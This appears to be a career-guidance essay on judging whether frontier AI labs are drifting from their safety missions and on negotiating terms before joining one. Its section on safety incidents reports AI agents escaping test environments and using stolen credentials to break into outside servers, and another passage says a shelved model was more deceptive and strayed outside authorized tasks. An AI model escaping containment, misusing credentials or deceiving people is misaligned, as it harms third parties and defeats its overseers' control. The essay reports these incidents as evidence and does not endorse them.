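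Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 got far more attention. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, nearly all of it at OpenAI, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

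Coxon's complaint is about the whole industry. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise, and he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also told Mills that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up the shares is evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show that he was right.

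The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, may be more useful to someone thinking of working there. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A senior employee could write this publicly and in his own name, which is mild evidence of openness at Anthropic. His reply also means that someone could join a lab that had not drifted at all and still help build something its own experts don't know how to control.

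Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, doubts the insiders' estimates. He thinks Coxon was sincere and that many lab employees share his views, but he considers the risk of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing. He also argues that people at the labs, especially Anthropic, have lost touch with how others see the technology.

Publicity is a poor guide to how much a resignation shows about a lab. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days and Leike's drew 6.1 million, yet Leike's is much better evidence about his employer. Counting resignations can also mislead, and is unfair to Anthropic in particular, because a lab that recruits people who are worried about AI will lose more of them to that worry.

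Dismissals are harder to judge because the two sides usually disagree about the reason. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni said they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

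If OpenAI punished Korbak for answering an investigator honestly, that would be stronger evidence of drift than most of the resignations. But well-run companies also fire people who leak secrets, and OpenAI did not give details. The best outside check would be METR's account of what Korbak gave it and whether OpenAI had authorized him to do so.

### Pledges that weaken across the industry

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, grades AI companies on safety. Its reviewers found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their systems approached dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic still ranked first, with a C+. The seven reviewers include prominent advocates of stronger action on AI, so the grades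 reflect a demanding standard, but anyone can check the finding about pledges by comparing the companies' old and new policies.

Labs have similarly loosened their limits on military work. According to the institute's report, companies that once broadly prohibited such work now do it. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* reports that rivals accepted the Pentagon's terms after Anthropic refused them, and that Google later agreed to similar ones.

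Meta was never founded as a safety organization, so a loss of founding ideals can't explain its retreat. Competition can explain all four retreats. A weakened pledge is therefore weak evidence of how one lab differs from the others. In the earlier example's terms, if 90% of drifting labs and 80% of sound ones would weaken a pledge under this much pressure, seeing one do so raises the probability that it is drifting from 50% to only about 53%.

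Competition doesn't excuse the labs' drift. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for trust on the grounds that they would handle this pressure better than ordinary companies. If they abandon their pledges as easily as Meta, their founding protections have little effect. We learn more about a lab's character when it acts differently from its rivals, so Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is more informative than its weaker pledge. An outsider can compare what each company kept, how openly it announced the change, and whether the new promise still requires a significant sacrifice.

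### Leaders' outside investments

Some lab leaders own shares in companies that do business with their lab. Wired reported in 2023 that OpenAI had signed a non-binding agreement in 2019 to buy $51 million of chips from Rain AI, a start-up in which Altman had personally invested more than $1 million. Altman also owned shares in Reddit when OpenAI made a deal in 2024 to use Reddit's content. OpenAI disclosed his stake and said its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it.

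When a lab does business with a company its chief executive has invested in, the explanation is often innocent. Altman invested in many technology companies before he ran OpenAI full time, and a large AI company buys from much of the technology industry. OpenAI handled the Reddit deal in the usual way, by disclosing Altman's interest and letting someone else decide.

If a lab overpays a supplier because its chief executive owns part of the supplier, that shows the chief executive puts private interests ahead of the lab and the board can't or won't stop it. This is different from mission drift, because the lab's investors lose as well as its mission. It still matters because the board is also supposed to stop an unsafe release.

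A large stake in the lab itself is a more direct motive for drift. According to Axios, Brockman acknowledged in court in 2026 that his stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm, whose value depends on OpenAI's growth, might be worth more than $20 billion. That would be thousands of times the amount Altman reportedly invested in Rain.

Readers can check Anthropic's S-1 filing for transactions of more than $120,000 in which a director, executive or large shareholder has a material interest. US securities rules require such filings to describe these transactions, usually under the heading "Certain Relationships and Related Party Transactions". OpenAI's draft filing is confidential, so outsiders must rely on news reports and court testimony until it becomes public.

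### Lobbying that contradicts public statements

In 2023 Altman toured world capitals calling for AI regulation. Time then obtained documents showing that in 2022 OpenAI had argued to European officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as "high risk" under the EU's AI Act, a label that would have brought strict legal duties. The final text moved closer to OpenAI's position. OpenAI said that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

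A company can sincerely want regulation and still think a particular bill is bad. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risks, arguing that such rules should be federal. This is a respectable position, and a candidate can test OpenAI's sincerity by checking whether it later backed a federal bill with comparable duties. A lab that supports regulation in general but opposes every bill that would bind it is probably insincere.

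Anthropic's conduct on the same bill was mixed. It asked for amendments that weakened the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Critics can say that Anthropic weakened a safety bill, and defenders can reply that it helped a workable one pass the legislature.

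Lobbying is one of the easier signs to check. Companies that lobby the US Congress must file quarterly reports on their spending and the bills involved, and California's official bill analyses list supporters and opponents. The federal reports rarely show what lobbyists asked for, so a company's letters to legislators are more useful where they exist. Executives' political donations are also worth checking, although they may reflect personal views. For example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI.

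### Why a safety incident alone does not show drift

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also broken out of tests and gained access to real computer systems, and that the two companies made their announcements about a week apart.

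These incidents are serious evidence about how dangerous the technology is, but much weaker evidence about a lab's motives. Nobody yet knows how to make such agents reliably safe, so a lab with good intentions could have the same failures. A careful lab may report more incidents than a careless one because it tests more, watches more closely and admits what it finds. Treating every disclosure as proof of drift would also give labs a reason to disclose less.

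The decisions before and after an incident are more revealing than the incident itself. It would be strong evidence of drift if staff had warned of the specific weakness and leaders had overruled them to save time, or if the lab had hidden the incident from those affected. OpenAI brought in METR, which published a detailed report in late August, and both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. But OpenAI also told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, as Nolan reports. OpenAI may have fixed the problem by then, or it may have been unwilling to let the problem disrupt its schedule. METR's report and any internal warnings that emerge from California's lawsuit should help to tell these explanations apart.

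### Signs in the other direction

Anyone who counts only bad signs will eventually conclude that every lab is drifting. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, is a substantial reason to think otherwise. Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. Jain became head of safety in the July merger, so the decision also counts against the fear that the merger had left safety staff unable to stop a release.

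Holding the model back was a real but limited sacrifice for OpenAI, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers also don't want an agent that deceives them, so a lab interested only in revenue might have done the same. Suppose 60% of sound labs and 40% of drifting labs would have shelved the model. Someone who had put the odds at 2 to 1 in favor of drift would then lower them to 1.33 to 1, which reduces the probability of drift from 67% to 57%.

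In November OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, place assessors inside the company. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic had given METR similar access a month earlier, so competition may explain some of this openness, as it does some of the weakened pledges. The agreements still make it harder for OpenAI to hide a problem. They will be better evidence once the assessors have published, especially if OpenAI lets them report something damaging without redaction or delay.

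## Deciding whether to join, and on what terms

Advisers who worry about AI's dangers disagree about whether anyone should work at a frontier lab. Some say no one should, because they think labs mainly speed up progress toward systems that nobody knows how to control. They also think the labs' safety teams mostly make the next model easier to sell or give the company an excuse to continue. Their standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It helps make models do what people want, but it also helped turn chatbots into a successful product.

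In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours says the answer depends on the role, the company and the person. It accepts that most jobs at these companies probably speed up dangerous progress, and advises against them unless the candidate strongly trusts the lab. But it thinks some jobs in safety research, security and policy reduce risk more than they add to it. 80,000 Hours last substantially updated the review in August 2024, before OpenAI's recapitalization and Anthropic's narrower promise to pause, so its comparison of the companies is out of date. It also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

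Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in a May 2026 conversation with Qureshi that companies are unlikely to pause voluntarily, so a pause would need broad political support. He did not rank the labs, but said that many useful jobs are outside them. METR, for example, had about 30 promising projects and only enough staff for one or two a quarter. Other options include the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, research nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research, think tanks and universities.

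In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude, although he put the chance that such technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks a careful lab can do things outsiders can't, such as sharing credible evidence of danger from its own models. He believes this outweighs Anthropic's contribution to the AI race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He would judge his own job by its own effects even if Anthropic did more harm than good.

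Both sides agree that most lab jobs speed AI up. They disagree about whether a particular safety job prevents more harm than it enables. That varies too much between jobs for "never join a lab" to be a good rule, but it is a good default for anyone who can't say what harm their own work would prevent.

### "Someone else would do it anyway"

On this argument, if a lab's second choice for a job would do 90% as much as its first choice, the first choice adds only 10% of any harm or benefit by accepting. A candidate who discounts the harm because someone else would cause it must also discount the benefits of the safety work.

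80,000 Hours finds the argument that someone else would do the job anyway weak for other reasons. An offer is evidence that the candidate would do the job better than the next person, and so would do more harm if the job is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent, so one more recruit probably means more work gets done. Common-sense morality also weighs against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it.

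A committed person could make a large difference by taking a safety job that would otherwise go to someone equally skilled who doesn't care much about the risks. The difference is probably smaller at Anthropic, which attracts many committed people. Carlsmith acknowledges that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent, but he joined anyway because he thought this particular job suited him unusually well.

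### What one employee can change

Some safety researchers argue that even ten worried employees could do useful work at a careless lab by collecting evidence of danger, monitoring how the company uses its own models, and doing alignment research. They would have little influence, so their work would have to demand so little of the company that leaving them alone was easier than firing them. Skeptics with experience of large AI companies reply that almost every useful safeguard makes somebody's work harder. One of them guessed that such a group would get about 0.3% of the lab's computing power. OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team 20%, but the team never got close to that.

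Planning to blow the whistle in an emergency is also risky. Junior staff may not see the most sensitive information, a person can usually blow the whistle only once, and there may be no single moment when the danger is obvious to outsiders.

80,000 Hours says that changing a lab's culture should not be a major reason to join. But its newer page, *What should you do next?*, tells lab employees that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, and OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments. The other two are Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, who are both better known for what they did after leaving. Leung is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project.

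Influence inside a lab can be valuable, but it can end quickly. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports the account of Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026. Balesni says he worked with OpenAI's executives and board on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible to humans, which an outsider could hardly have done. He also says OpenAI told him it had lost trust in him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch helps AI whistleblowers and takes the researchers' side, and OpenAI disputes their account. Either way, a candidate should treat influence as a possible bonus and choose a job worth doing without it.

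### 1. Imagine the job at a lab that has drifted

Nobody can reliably predict whether a lab will drift, so the safest jobs are those that would still do good if it did. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is. Security staff protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from criminals and foreign governments. A theft from a reckless lab would be at least as dangerous as one from a careful lab. By contrast, promoting a lab that has drifted does harm, because a good communications team makes its misleading claims more convincing.

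The value of many safety jobs depends partly on whether the lab can be trusted. Tests for dangerous capabilities are useful if someone acts on the results, but leaders who want to release a model anyway can cite the tests as reassurance. The work keeps more of its value if outside evaluators or a regulator also see the results. Alignment research can help other labs if the employee is free to publish it. The case for working on training larger models depends most on trusting the lab, because that work probably speeds up progress the most.

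The job can also change. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try out for other roles instead. A candidate should ask for the team and duties in writing, and treat a later reassignment as a new job offer that they can refuse.

### 2. Question people who stayed and people who left

Most current employees will answer honestly, but the lab has selected them for their belief in it, as 80,000 Hours warns. Former employees are a selected group too, since contented people are more likely to stay. It helps to ask both groups the same factual questions and see where their answers differ:

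1. When did a safety concern last delay a release or change a product, and what did that cost the company?
2. How much computing power and how many staff did this team request last year, and how much did it get?
3. Who can overrule the head of this team, and when did that last happen?
4. Which safety commitment has the company loosened since you joined? Who objected, and do they still work here?
5. Has the company blocked or delayed anything this team wanted to publish?
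6. What may I tell METR or another outside evaluator, and where is that rule written down?
7. What would make you leave? (For former employees: what did make you leave, and did you sign anything that limits your answer?)

An account of a specific dispute and how it ended is better evidence than an assurance that everyone cares about safety. Lab staff will probably mention well-known cases, such as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic's six-week training delay, so a candidate should ask for a smaller one that brought the company no good publicity. Confidentiality may rule out some details, but a manager should be able to say whether the team got roughly what it asked for.

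The question about outside evaluators matters especially at OpenAI. According to ABC News, the three fired researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged others from speaking freely about safety. Current staff can say whether that has happened.

### 3. Read the contract, including the exit papers

Until May 2024, OpenAI used departing employees' equity to pressure them into signing non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticizing the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

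An employee could therefore have worked at OpenAI for years, earned the shares, and learned only on leaving that they had to stay silent to keep them. OpenAI ended the practice, but Carlsmith lists secret non-disparagement agreements among the past criticisms of Anthropic, so a candidate at any lab should ask for the standard exit agreement before accepting an offer. The candidate should also check whether the company can cancel vested shares or stop former employees from selling them, and whether any document restricts criticism.

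A candidate can also negotiate the terms of the job. Before starting, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval only for public writing about his work there. He can write freely about other matters, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from enforcing contracts that prevent certain whistleblower reports. The table summarizes the law as described by FindLaw and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

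| Who reports | What they report | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | A suspected violation of the law, including SB 53 itself | Yes, if they tell a government agency, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem |
| Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nothing illegal has happened | Yes, if they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the relevant authority |
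| Contractors | Either of these | None under SB 53, unless a court treats them as employees |
| Anyone | Either of these, to a journalist, the public or a private evaluator such as METR | None under SB 53 |

The protection for reporting violations may be more useful. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires them to follow their own published safety frameworks. An employee who reasonably believes the company has broken either rule can report it without being on a safety team.

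The protection for reporting dangers is narrower. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* says a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve an AI that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. It is also unclear which employees qualify. Depending on how the law is read, it could cover everyone in information security or only a few members of the safety team. A candidate should ask the company to confirm in writing whether the job qualifies.

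If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. This helps the employee because employers usually give another reason for the dismissal. The state can fine a company $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a frontier lab, but an employee can also sue for damages and legal fees. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made the report every month, and normally share reports with directors every quarter.

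California's whistleblower protections exclude contractors, whom labs often hire to test models for dangers. The legislature removed contractors from the bill before passing it, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The protections also apply only to employment contracts under California law. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks for frontier AI, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), but a candidate there needs to check what those frameworks offer whistleblowers.

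A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. It was still a proposal in August 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a separate draft that would override state AI laws. Before making a report, anyone planning to rely on SB 53 should ask an employment lawyer whether it still applies.

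### 4. Write down what would make you leave

Because drift is gradual, an employee who decides only at the time whether a change is serious enough will probably find a reason to stay. An exit condition, a specific event written down before joining that would make the employee leave or formally reconsider, makes this harder. Here are two that would work:

- "I will resign if the company releases a model without a safeguard that its safety policy required on the day I signed. I have saved a copy of that policy."
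- "If my team gets less than half the computing power my manager promised for two quarters in a row, I will start applying for other jobs."

Both conditions name an event that the employee could observe, and saving a copy of the policy prevents the company from changing the condition by rewriting the document. A condition such as "I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously" is too vague to use because it names no event, and colleagues will always be able to point to something serious the company is doing about safety.

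A person's condition for leaving should also fit their reasons for joining. Carlsmith wrote publicly that he would consider it a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do the kind and amount of public writing he wanted.

Some important decisions can't be settled in advance. In an interview quoted under Carlsmith's post, Karnofsky said that as head of an AI company, he would stop if an AI could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether pausing would lead governments and rivals to act, or only invite ridicule. For cases like this, an employee can write down an event that would make them reconsider, such as the resignation of a named colleague whose judgment they trust.

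### 5. Keep the freedom to leave

Labs pay employees partly in shares that vest over several years, which makes them the superstakeholders described earlier. Suppose an offer includes $2 million in shares over four years, with nothing vesting until month 12 and equal monthly amounts after that. An employee who leaves at month 10 forfeits all the shares. At month 12, $500,000 vests at once, and each later month adds about $42,000. Someone who wants to leave at month 10 can therefore earn $500,000 by waiting two months. That is $250,000 a month, six times the later rate.

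The delay before any shares vest is called a cliff, and 12 months is the industry standard. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and decided to end it that December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's head of applications told staff the change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks. The change also means that someone who resigns early on principle forfeits less equity. Jacob Coxon told Mills that Anthropic's cliff was six months. Terms change, so a candidate should rely only on the written offer.

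The pressure to stay continues after the cliff. At month 24 in the example, equity worth $1 million at the grant price is still unvested. If the share price has doubled, that equity is worth $2 million, and about $83,000 of it vests each month. Leaving therefore costs most when the company is growing fastest, which may also be when commercial pressure on its mission is strongest.

An employee who budgets on salary alone can afford to lose unvested shares by quitting. Suppose the salary is $15,000 a month after tax. An employee who spends $12,000 a month and has saved $144,000 can live for a year without work, and could later accept a nonprofit's salary with modest cuts to spending. An employee who sells shares as they vest and spends $30,000 a month would use up the same savings in less than five months. Few employers except other frontier labs could support that spending, so quitting one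 lab would probably mean joining another.

Carlsmith accepted Anthropic's shares, partly so that he could donate more, but planned his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or the shares lost value. A commenter on his post objected that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by saying it isn't. An Anthropic employee replied that the company matched shares pledged to charity, on up to half of early employees' equity and a quarter of later employees'. Pledging shares only partly answers the objection, because an employee who cares about the charity will still want the share price to rise.

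Friends outside the company matter for the same reason as savings. 80,000 Hours advises against talking only to people whose income depends on the lab's success. One friend outside the company should have a copy of your exit conditions and permission to ask about them.

Reviews are best held outside the months just before a large vesting date. With a 12-month cliff, an employee who holds a review in month 10 would give up $500,000 by deciding to leave. Month 3 is better, because the employee knows the job by then and has less to lose. Month 13 is also better, because the first shares have vested. After that, a review every six months is reasonable, with an extra one whenever the lab rewrites its safety policy or replaces the head of the employee's team.
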